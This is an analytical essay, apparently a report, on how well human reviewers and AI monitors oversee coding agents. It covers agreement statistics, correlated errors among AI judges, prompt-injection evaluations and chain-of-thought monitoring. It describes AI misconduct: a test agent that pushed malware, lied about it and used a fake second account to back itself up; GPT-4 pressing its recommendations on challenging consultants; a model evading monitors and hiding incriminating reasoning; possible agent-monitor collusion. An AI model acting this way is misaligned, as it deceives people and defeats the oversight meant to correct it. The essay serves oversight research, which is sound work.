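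Replacing the model can also change the standard the monitor applies. In the Caper tests, a weaker judge given the same report of effects allowed harm in 33.3% of dangerous tasks, compared with 7.8% for the stronger one. Anthropic has already moved auto mode's classifier to a newer model. For the engineer, the monitor is consistent only until the next update, which may happen even if she changes nothing.

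A monitor can also be consistently wrong. The AI classifier in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* repeatedly counted a rule as enforceable because it mentioned a command, file or web address that a permission setting could block, even when the setting could not express the rule's whole condition. Only about 35% of the matches it reported were correct. A repeated error is easier to find than an occasional lapse, and one correction fixes it everywhere, but until then it affects every user in the same way.

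### Do people agree on what is risky?

If reasonable people disagree about an action, no monitor can match all of them. Researchers often measure agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more judges that discounts the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose three reviewers label half of all actions "safe", a quarter "needs approval" and a quarter "block". Two reviewers who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²). If pairs of reviewers actually agree on 70% of actions, kappa is (0.70 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.375), or 0.52.

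*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), a paper mainly about reviewer fatigue, reports this value, 0.52, for 125 agent actions. Turan takes it as evidence that there is no single correct answer about which actions are risky. But the reviewers were language models instructed to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, which is roughly what their instructions called for. Turan had also weighted the set towards ambiguous and deceptive cases. The 0.52 therefore measures how much three sets of instructions make models disagree on hard cases, and he acknowledges that it is only a proxy for human disagreement.

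Real people have agreed more closely in several studies. Three security experts labelled 200 permission scenarios from Jing and colleagues and were unanimous on 186, with a kappa of 0.91. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators agreed unanimously on the safety of 70 of 84 agent actions, though the researchers had dropped some ambiguous samples. In *OS-Sentinel* (2025), two annotators classified the behaviour of phone agents as safe or unsafe and reached 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, a similar statistic for two judges.

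These annotators had written guidelines and, presumably, time to read. They were deciding whether an action broke a stated rule, while a user at a permission prompt decides whether she is comfortable with it. The figures show that people can agree when they share a standard and the relevant facts, but none of these studies measured whether two engineers would make the same decision about a force-push on a busy afternoon.

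Longer records give reviewers more to disagree about. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same safety label to 128 of 160 complete agent sessions, or 80%. An AI judge agreed with individual annotators 78.1% of the time, so it disagreed with them about as often as they disagreed with each other. In such cases, a monitor's disagreement with one reviewer is weak evidence that the monitor is wrong.

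Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and a written policy can settle that. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of the AI judges' verdicts changed, in a sample deliberately weighted toward ambiguous cases. Nearly all the changes went from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should have. An organisation can therefore make a monitor stricter or more lenient by changing its instructions, but people have to choose the standard first.

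## Which is harder to manipulate?

Even a judge with a clear standard can be led to the wrong decision. An agent seeking approval to delete branches could argue that nobody has touched them for months and that removing them is routine. It could supply false evidence, such as a backup that doesn't exist or an invented colleague who confirms that the branches are no longer in use. Or it could produce so much material that the reviewer approves the deletion because she can't check it all. An agent could try any of these tactics on a monitor too.

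The defence depends on the kind of manipulation. A judge can ignore an argument and decide on the facts, but false evidence changes what the facts appear to be, so the judge has to check it against a source the agent doesn't control. Limits on how much an agent may write, or how often it may try, help against volume.

### Persuasion by argument

In written conversation, the best AI systems change people's minds more than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who tried to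 persuade them, and rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included members of the public, canvassers from a fundraising firm and competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

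| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control (points) | AI systems' lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching but still trailed the AI system by 4.1 points afterwards. During the coaching, they practised against the system and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

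Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

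The fourth experiment measured behavior. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years competed with an AI system to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems in these experiments were instructed to persuade, which coding agents normally aren't. But a model may argue for its answer without being told to. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check GPT-4's work as they analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 added more supporting statistics. If she pressed further, it apologised, flattered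 her and promised to be careful, but kept the same conclusion. When she kept questioning it, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, its logic and their working relationship. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, the large amount of unrequested data could lead experts to override their own judgement.

This study is weaker evidence than the persuasion experiments. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 were probably the subset who challenged the model. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, a model that stood by its recommendation wasn't necessarily misleading anyone. Walsh describes how GPT-4 responded to challenges, but not how often those responses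 led consultants to accept a wrong answer. Still, the study is a good reason not to rely on an AI system's defence of its own work, and the researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

### How much of this applies to a reviewer?

A reviewer can often settle a question by looking something up. For example, she can check a list of branches and their owners to see whether a command would delete a colleague's work, although no record can settle whether a policy is a good idea. If she checks the list, the quality of the agent's argument hardly matters.

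Access to the record helps a reviewer only if she uses it, and approval fatigue makes that less likely. If she reads the agent's summary instead, she is in much the same position as the participants in the persuasion experiments, because she gets many claims from a fluent writer faster than she can check them. Being inclined to refuse at first may not protect her from being persuaded. Among participants who had opposed the position they discussed, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with between 24% and 34% of those who talked to people, depending on the group.

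Expertise seems to offer only modest protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. But knowing about immigration policy differs from knowing one's own code, and an engineer who can picture exactly what a command will do may be much harder to persuade.

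The effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, with the AI systems' effect down from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect a gate, because a command runs as soon as the reviewer approves it.

Limiting how much an agent may write in support of a request would probably help, but the AI systems still moved opinions by nearly ten points when restricted to human length and speed. The experiment restricted length and speed together, so it doesn't show whether a word limit alone would be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could sway the people who audit them, but none of their participants was reviewing an agent's actions.

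### A test agent and an open-source maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent used false identities to try to manipulate a real reviewer. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute was testing how well agents could solve challenges on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for security exercises. It ran 122 attempts with seven models. To find the limits of what the models could do, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

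One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, mistook myNetwork, a real network-scanning program on GitHub, for part of the exercise. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the developer's email address used a web domain that the agent had come across in its test environment. Under the name miraholt31, the agent submitted a pull request containing hidden malware. If the project's maintainer had accepted this proposed change, the malware could have reached anyone who used the program.

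Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to work on when he spotted the malware and posted a public warning. According to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a syndicated Reuters story, the agent insisted that the code was harmless, altered its code to cover its tracks, and created a second account to agree with it. The account was in the name of Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that summarizes the agent's reasoning. The agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal so that the two would look independent. The first account then thanked the second for its "independent verification".

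Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, assessed it with help from Anthropic's Claude chatbot, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then closed the pull request for security reasons. The agent had also sent emails under false names and planted hidden instructions on GitHub for the developer's own coding agent, so it was trying to manipulate both people and machines. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

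AISI took about three days to notice the unsanctioned activity, which began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, its security team received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within about an hour of the alert, they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. A later search of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

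The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, because AISI had no monitor evaluating the agents' actions in real time. The timeline that Willison reproduces spans 34.5 hours, so even a monitor that checked every half hour would have had dozens of chances to intervene. AISI says it is now adding monitoring that can flag or block such actions as they happen.

### How much weight can one refusal bear?

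The refusal shows that people can resist a persistent and deceptive agent. AISI credits a human maintainer, but Demir had warned the maintainer, and Demir had help from a sandbox and a chatbot. He settled the matter by running the code, and the result did not depend on how convincing the two accounts were.

One case can't show how often people would refuse. If half of all maintainers would have accepted the code, a single attempt would still have failed half the time. Luck also played a part, since Demir happened to be looking for projects that week. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance" instead of a technical barrier. Successful deceptions are also less likely to become known, so the known cases probably make reviewers look better than they are.

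The conditions were unusual too. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. Marchandon, Satter and O'Hare report in *Comment un étudiant texan a dénoncé une tentative de piratage* that Anthropic said the test conditions did not represent any of its production models. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. These are good reasons to doubt that such attempts are common, but we learn little from them about how well people would resist one.

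The maintainer also had less reason to trust the agent than most reviewers would, because the pull request came from a stranger. An engineer reviewing her own coding agent's work may have worked happily with it for months.

The invented engineer was credible because Demir and the maintainer could see only what the two accounts had posted. A log of the agent's actions would have shown that one agent controlled both. With that log, a person or a monitor could have detected the deception, so access to information may matter more here than whether the reviewer is human or automated.

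### Withholding the agent's explanations

Monitors usually have such a log, and the main way to make them harder to manipulate is to have them judge the agent's actions without reading its account of them. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from auto mode's classifier because they could contain a persuasive excuse, such as that the user had implicitly approved the action or that the agent had created what it was about to delete.

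Anthropic also withholds command output and the contents of files and web pages from the classifier, because an attacker's instructions would arrive there. The classifier rarely needs this material. For example, it can block a command that sends out passwords without reading the file that prompted it.

This defence doesn't seem to make the monitor less accurate, since the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it received the withheld messages and output. However, Anthropic gives no figure for the drop and doesn't say which of the two caused it. If the messages did, an agent's explanation can mislead a monitor even when the agent is trying to help rather than deceive.

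The drawback is that the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel her job without naming it, and the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have found that name by looking up her jobs, or it may have invented it, and the classifier can't tell which. Anthropic accepts this in return for protection against prompt injection. The facts that Claude Code now looks up for the classifier replace some of the missing information, and they reach the classifier without the agent's interpretation.

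Withholding the agent's reasoning can also hide a bad motive. In the AISI incident, anyone who read the agent's reasoning would have learned why it was delaying the second comment, but the comment alone looked like an ordinary opinion. Anthropic therefore regards action-level blocking and chain-of-thought monitoring as complementary. Blocking can still stop an agent that conceals its reasoning, as long as its action breaks a rule.

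Monitors can be misled too, and Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this about OpenAI's Auto-review. OpenAI automatically stops a run after repeated refusals to discourage agents from gaming the reviewer. This also limits how many chances a persistent agent gets.

The defence also fails if the agent persuades the user instead. Auto mode treats her messages as evidence of what she has authorised. If the agent talks her into approving a dangerous deletion, the classifier receives a real approval, with nothing to show how the agent obtained it. Rules that her instructions can't override, such as the one against sending secrets outside, still apply.

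Human reviewers could have some of the same protection if their employer gave them the original request, the command and a report of its effects, but not the agent's commentary. This is easier to arrange for a colleague than for the engineer, who may have been reading the agent's messages all morning.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well coding agents resist prompt injection, and published the results in its August announcement about auto mode. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with Auto-review, 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded.

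| | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code (average of three) | 0% | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The second column matters more for judging the monitors. Without auto mode, attacks on the Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. The zero is therefore good evidence about the Claude models but very weak evidence about their monitor. In Codex, successful attacks fell from about 137 without Auto-review to about 42 with it, a drop of roughly 70%. Auto-review probably caused some of this drop, but the setting without it, Full Access, also switches off the sandbox, so the sandbox may explain some of it too.

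Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, so the test left out any safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic says the results measure the underlying models and not every safeguard a customer might have. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, which Anthropic notes could change the results.

The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, which was not among those tested. This makes the comparison between the newer models roughly fair, but it also means none of them faced attacks tailored to it. Real attackers may have more time and a specific target.

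The effective sample is smaller than 720, because ten runs of one scenario are likely to turn out alike. Zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4% if the runs were fully independent, and up to about 4% if each scenario always produced the same result. Likewise, the 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol could have come from as few as five scenarios.

### How a weakness spreads

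Suppose an attacker sends the same malicious change to 1,000 software projects. If each project has its own human reviewer, and each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of accepting the change, the attacker gets into about 50 projects. If all the projects instead rely on one monitor, and the change has a 5% chance of exploiting a weakness in it, the average is still 50. But the attacker now has a 5% chance of getting into all 1,000 projects, and otherwise gets into none.

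Which arrangement is safer depends on how many successes the attacker needs. If one is enough, perhaps because thousands of companies use each program, separate reviewers are poor protection. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one reviewer has accepted the change is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the world could recover from 50 compromised projects but not from 1,000, the shared monitor is more dangerous.

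In practice, people share many weaknesses, so their mistakes aren't independent. In the persuasion experiments, the AI systems had a significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of the 49 groups of participants that Hackenburg and colleagues examined, including groups defined by demographics, politics and psychology. Copies of a monitor can also differ somewhat, because users can change some of auto mode's settings and the same model can answer the same question differently. But Anthropic gives every user's classifier the same core instructions, so any weakness in them probably affects many customers. A monitor built on the same model as the working agent may also share the agent's flaws.

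Differences between people also help in a way the example leaves out, because one suspicious person on a public project can warn everyone else, as Demir did. Copies of a monitor are much less likely to disagree, so if one passes a malicious change, the others probably will too.

A repair to a shared automated monitor reaches every user, just as a weakness does. After Apollo Research's attacks on auto mode, Anthropic could strengthen the classifier once for everybody, whereas nobody could retrain every maintainer on GitHub. But Anthropic can repair only the weaknesses it knows about, and it learned of these because it had paid outsiders to look for them.

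## Can one AI system be trusted to watch another?

A weakness that the monitor shares with the working agent may be harder to find than those Apollo Research exposed in auto mode. Suppose the same model proposes to delete the remote branches and then judges the proposal. If it took "old branches" to include those on the server when it wrote the command, it may well read the request the same way when reviewing it. It may also be too lenient towards work that resembles its own. And if the model pursued a goal of its own, the monitor might let harmful actions through on purpose.

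Researchers have measured shared mistakes and leniency, but deliberate collusion between an agent and its monitor is still a hypothesis. OpenAI's internal monitor found no coherent scheming in its first five months, but this is only mildly reassuring because a colluding monitor wouldn't report scheming either.

### How much does a second monitor add?

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and either can block an action. If their errors are independent, the second misses a tenth of what the first lets through, so 1% of dangerous actions get past both. If they miss exactly the same actions, 10% get past both, and the second monitor adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the two miss rates and *r* the correlation between the misses:

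share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + *r*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

With two miss rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × *r*.

Some realistic values of *r* come from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product labels for online shopping. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family (a line of related models, such as Claude or GPT) and 0.34 across families. If monitors' misses were equally correlated, two monitors from the same family would together miss 5.8% of dangerous actions, and two from different families would miss 4.1%. Even the lower rate is about four times the 1% expected if their misses were independent. Labelling products is very different from judging commands, so these figures are only illustrative.

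Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. When *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth fewer independent judges than it contains:

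effective number of judges = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges, so the nine together are about as informative as 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs they judged. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

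Some of this may happen because the models interpret the instructions the same way. About half of the unanimous mistakes came from models answering "contradiction" too readily, which a clearer definition might correct. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar loss on other tasks, where ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. If three monitors approve the branch deletion, their approvals should therefore count for much less than three independent opinions.

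### Are models' mistakes becoming more alike?

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of shared blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It uses the same formula as the kappa statistic for human annotators, but defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 81% of the time and would pick the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 81.3%. If the models actually agree on 92% of questions, CAPA is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.57. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would. The full measure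 also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked each written answer right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which the researchers used to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

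Part of that correlation exists because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After the team controlled for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but it doesn't require favouritism. A judge without an answer key relies on its own judgement, so it will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. To correct this kind of error, a monitor needs information from outside the model, such as a list of who owns each branch.

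The researchers sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same pattern, along with more agreement on wrong answers between models that shared a developer or an architecture. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had publicly described a connection. Monitors bought from two vendors may therefore differ less than a customer would expect.

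These studies used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, and a correlation can't show what caused the similarity. They show that models often make the same mistakes, but not how often today's monitors and agents overlook the same dangerous command.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested monitors that screen requests to a chatbot and found that they mainly flagged requests the chatbot would have refused anyway. The monitors and the chatbot both tended to react to explicit wording, so a harmful request in milder language could get past both. The tests used single requests in English, not the actions of an agent. Even so, the results are a good reason to measure a monitor's miss rate on dangerous actions that the working agent would actually take. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions meet that standard because they came from real sessions.

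### Do AI judges favour their own family?

Favouritism is hard to measure because when a model prefers its own family's answers, those answers may actually be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Who Judges Matters* by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. They collected 9,312 judgements from four families of freely downloadable models, and no model judged its own output. Qwen's answers, for instance, won 62.0% of the available support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. All four families received extra support from their own judge, between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points.

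Controlling for human opinions of the answers did not reduce the effect, but those opinions were noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may partly explain the effect. Judges could more easily predict text from their own family, and accounting for this reduced the statistical effect by 61%.

The same tendency appears in other kinds of judgement. Judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked medical answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than other judges did. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, recent Claude, Gemini and GPT models were slightly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family. But *Play Favorites* (2025) found that two older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own output, and that a small Llama model was biased against its own.

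A model is also more lenient when it reviews its own action in the conversation where it took that action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up to the model's own work. The models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a prompt injection. Giving the models more room to reason did not consistently help.

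However, telling a model in a fresh conversation that the action came from the same model did not produce the bias. Auto mode and Auto-review both make a separate call to a model instead of asking the working agent to review itself, so they should avoid most of this problem. Developers who build self-reviewing agents can still underestimate the bias if they test them on fixed examples written by other models, because it is much weaker on work the model didn't produce.

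### What 248,641 pull requests show

If AI reviewers approved their own product's code without scrutiny, they might comment on it less than on other products' code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, collected 248,641 pull requests that an AI coding product had written and an AI product had reviewed. The same product reviewed 208,145 of these and a different one reviewed 45,269, including 4,773 that received both kinds of review. Four products had reviewed enough of both their own and other products' code to compare.

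| Reviewer | Comments per pull request from other products | Comments per pull request from the same product |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 1.49 | 2.35 |
| OpenAI Codex | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Devin | 1.09 | 1.80 |
| Amazon Q | 4.94 | 8.08 |

Three of the four AI reviewers left 58% to 65% more comments on their own product's code. That is some evidence against the simplest form of favouritism, but it doesn't show that the reviewers were stricter with their own product. A minority of pull requests with very many comments accounted for most of the gap, and Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not match own-product pull requests with the others for size, programming language or project.

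The study also compares products, which may not correspond to models because two products can run on the same model and one product can use several. The researchers did not check whether the comments were correct or count the bugs that reviewers missed. A reviewer could leave ten comments about style and overlook the same security flaw as the agent that wrote the code. The researchers propose an experiment that would settle more by planting known defects in realistic changes and comparing how many the same model, a related model and an unrelated model find.

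### A different job, a different model or a different kind of check

One reply to the objection is that the monitor doesn't need different abilities from the working agent if it has a different job, because the monitor has no branches to clean up. This reply is strong when the concern is overeagerness. Trębacz and colleagues, who gave Auto-review a separate agent for this reason, add that a separate approval decision is easier to evaluate and improve. But a separate job helps less with blind spots, and it would not stop a model that was hiding its aims in both roles.

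An OpenAI researcher who worked on the company's internal monitor has answered the objection by saying that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors. It relies mainly on its most powerful models but also uses older ones. An older model might not share a fault that appeared in a newer one. Small models are a less reliable source of variety, because developers often train them to imitate a larger model and may pass on its faults. The researcher also argued that the main problem OpenAI sees is an obsession with completing the task, not a hidden long-term goal.

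A monitor from another developer should differ more from the system it watches, though the correlations across model families suggest the gain will be limited. Using one also requires sending the session's records to another company, unless the customer can run the model on its own machines.

Checks that don't use a language model can differ much more from the AI they watch. A sandbox with no network access stops the deletion on the shared server whether or not any model recognises the danger. AISI discovered its runaway agent through a network traffic alert, not a judgement about the agent's intentions. Trębacz and colleagues describe using a model as trading the predictability of traditional security for flexibility. A fixed rule can stop every deletion on the server, but it can't separate the ones the engineer wanted from the rest.

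### The strongest monitor or the most different one?

Suppose the first monitor misses 10 of 100 dangerous actions. The engineer's company can add a strong monitor from the same family, which misses 5, or a weaker one from another family, which misses 40. In the worst case, the strong monitor's 5 misses are all among the first monitor's 10, so 5 actions get past both. If the weaker monitor's errors are fully independent of the first's, it misses 4 of those 10, making it a slightly better second check.

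That advantage disappears quickly. With a correlation of 0.2, well below the averages that Kohli and *SynthAVE* found, about 7 actions would get past both the first monitor and the weaker one. The weaker monitor would probably raise more false alarms too. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) compared 24 monitors directly and found that skill mattered, but different origins brought no detectable benefit.

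How the monitors combine their verdicts also matters. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better, because under majority voting several weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its members. If any single monitor can block an action, adding a weak one can't increase misses, but it can add false alarms. Two monitors that each block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block up to 0.8%.

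For catching ordinary mistakes, the evidence supports spending first on the strongest monitor. The best reason to add a different monitor is the risk of collusion, since the most capable model may also be the one whose motives are hardest to verify. Having an older model read a sample of sessions is a relatively cheap safeguard, even if it rarely finds anything new.

### What the chain of thought adds

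Better information, such as the agent's written reasoning, can help a monitor even when it closely resembles the agent. According to the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, OpenAI found across 13 evaluations that monitors reading the chain of thought did substantially better than those that saw only actions. Longer reasoning generally helped too.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only if that text reflects what is driving the model's behaviour, and the text may be less informative in future models. Gizmodo notes that a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents.

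OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. Astra sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text.

Those tests show what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. OpenAI says Astra is better aligned overall and received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may also raise fewer flags when that reasoning reveals less, so the drop in flags is hard to interpret on its own. OpenAI also relies on separate alignment tests and concludes that developers need ways to audit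 models beyond reading the chain of thought.

Some outside experts are more worried about future models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run a calculation through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more computation before it writes any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry standard on keeping models' reasoning readable.

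A less informative chain of thought would weaken monitors that depend on it, such as OpenAI's internal one. It would have little direct effect on auto mode's classifier or Auto-review, which don't read it.

### Who checks the monitor?

A second AI system that checks the monitor would also need checking, because it may share the monitor's blind spots. At some point people have to compare the monitor's verdicts with their own. They can't check everything, so they need to know how much a sample can reveal.

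Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the monitor misses 10% of those. About one in 10,000 of the actions it approves is then dangerous. People would have to read a random sample of about 30,000 approved actions to have a 95% chance of it including at least one dangerous action. At a minute each, that would take 500 hours. If they overlook half of the dangerous actions they read, they would have to read about 60,000 to have the same chance of catching one.

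Human reviewers can use their time better by reading cases where two monitors disagree or where an action would be hard to undo. But monitors with a shared blind spot will agree on the cases that matter most, so some of the sample still has to be random. OpenAI already has a more capable model review a random 5% of the activity its probes have cleared. People could also read a small part of what that model clears, which would give them a chance of finding something both layers tend to miss.

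AI judges can't take over much of this labelling. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The proof concerns evaluating models rather than monitoring agents, but the difficulty is similar because someone has to measure the judge's errors if they are unknown.

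People can measure a monitor's miss rate with much less work by planting dangerous actions. If they write 300 and the monitor misses 30, they can estimate its miss rate at 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 14%, without reading thousands of harmless commands. The estimate applies only to the kinds of danger they thought to plant, so they still need random sampling to look for others.

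## How should the work be divided between them?

Reading random samples, writing planted commands and answering an agent's requests all take time from the same people. An engineer who has half an hour a day and spends a minute on each request can make thirty careful judgements, while her agents may take thousands of actions. Turan imagines one monitor that passes five actions a day to a person and another that passes five hundred. The second may be less safe, although most people would expect the opposite. By the three-hundredth routine approval, the reviewer may well approve a malicious command along with everything else, because the harmless requests have used up the reviewer's attention.

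### From costs to a threshold

A monitor that scores actions for risk needs a threshold above which it calls a person, and the right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, *M* the cost of letting a dangerous action run, and *c* the cost of asking a person. Letting the action run costs *pM* on average. If the person always judges correctly, asking costs *c*. The monitor should therefore ask whenever

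*p* > *c* / *M*

Turan assigns a penalty of 50 to allowing an action that someone should have blocked and 1 to asking an unnecessary question, so the monitor should ask whenever the chance of danger is above 2%. Right at that threshold, 49 of every 50 questions would concern harmless actions, so a reviewer who approves nearly everything isn't necessarily being asked too often. For actions that only needed someone's approval, such as discarding work that exists on one machine, Turan lowers the penalty for a miss to 5, which raises the threshold to 20% under the same rule.

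Real reviewers miss things. If the reviewer overlooks a share *h* of the dangerous actions she is asked about, a question prevents less harm, and the rule becomes

*p* > *c* / [(1 − *h*)*M*]

With Turan's costs, the threshold for sending an action to a reviewer rises from 2% to 4% if the reviewer misses half of the dangerous actions, and to about 15% if the reviewer misses 86%, as Anthropic's testers did. It makes sense to send fewer cases to a poor reviewer, but this relies on the monitor to catch more of the dangerous actions. Improving the reviewer or blocking the action outright may be better.

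*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a similar rule for a junior AI agent that can hand its task to a more reliable senior. Let *b* be the junior's estimate of its chance of success, *q* the senior's reliability, *L* the cost of an error and *γ* the cost of handing over. At the end of a task, the junior should hand over when

*b* < *q* − *γ* / *L*

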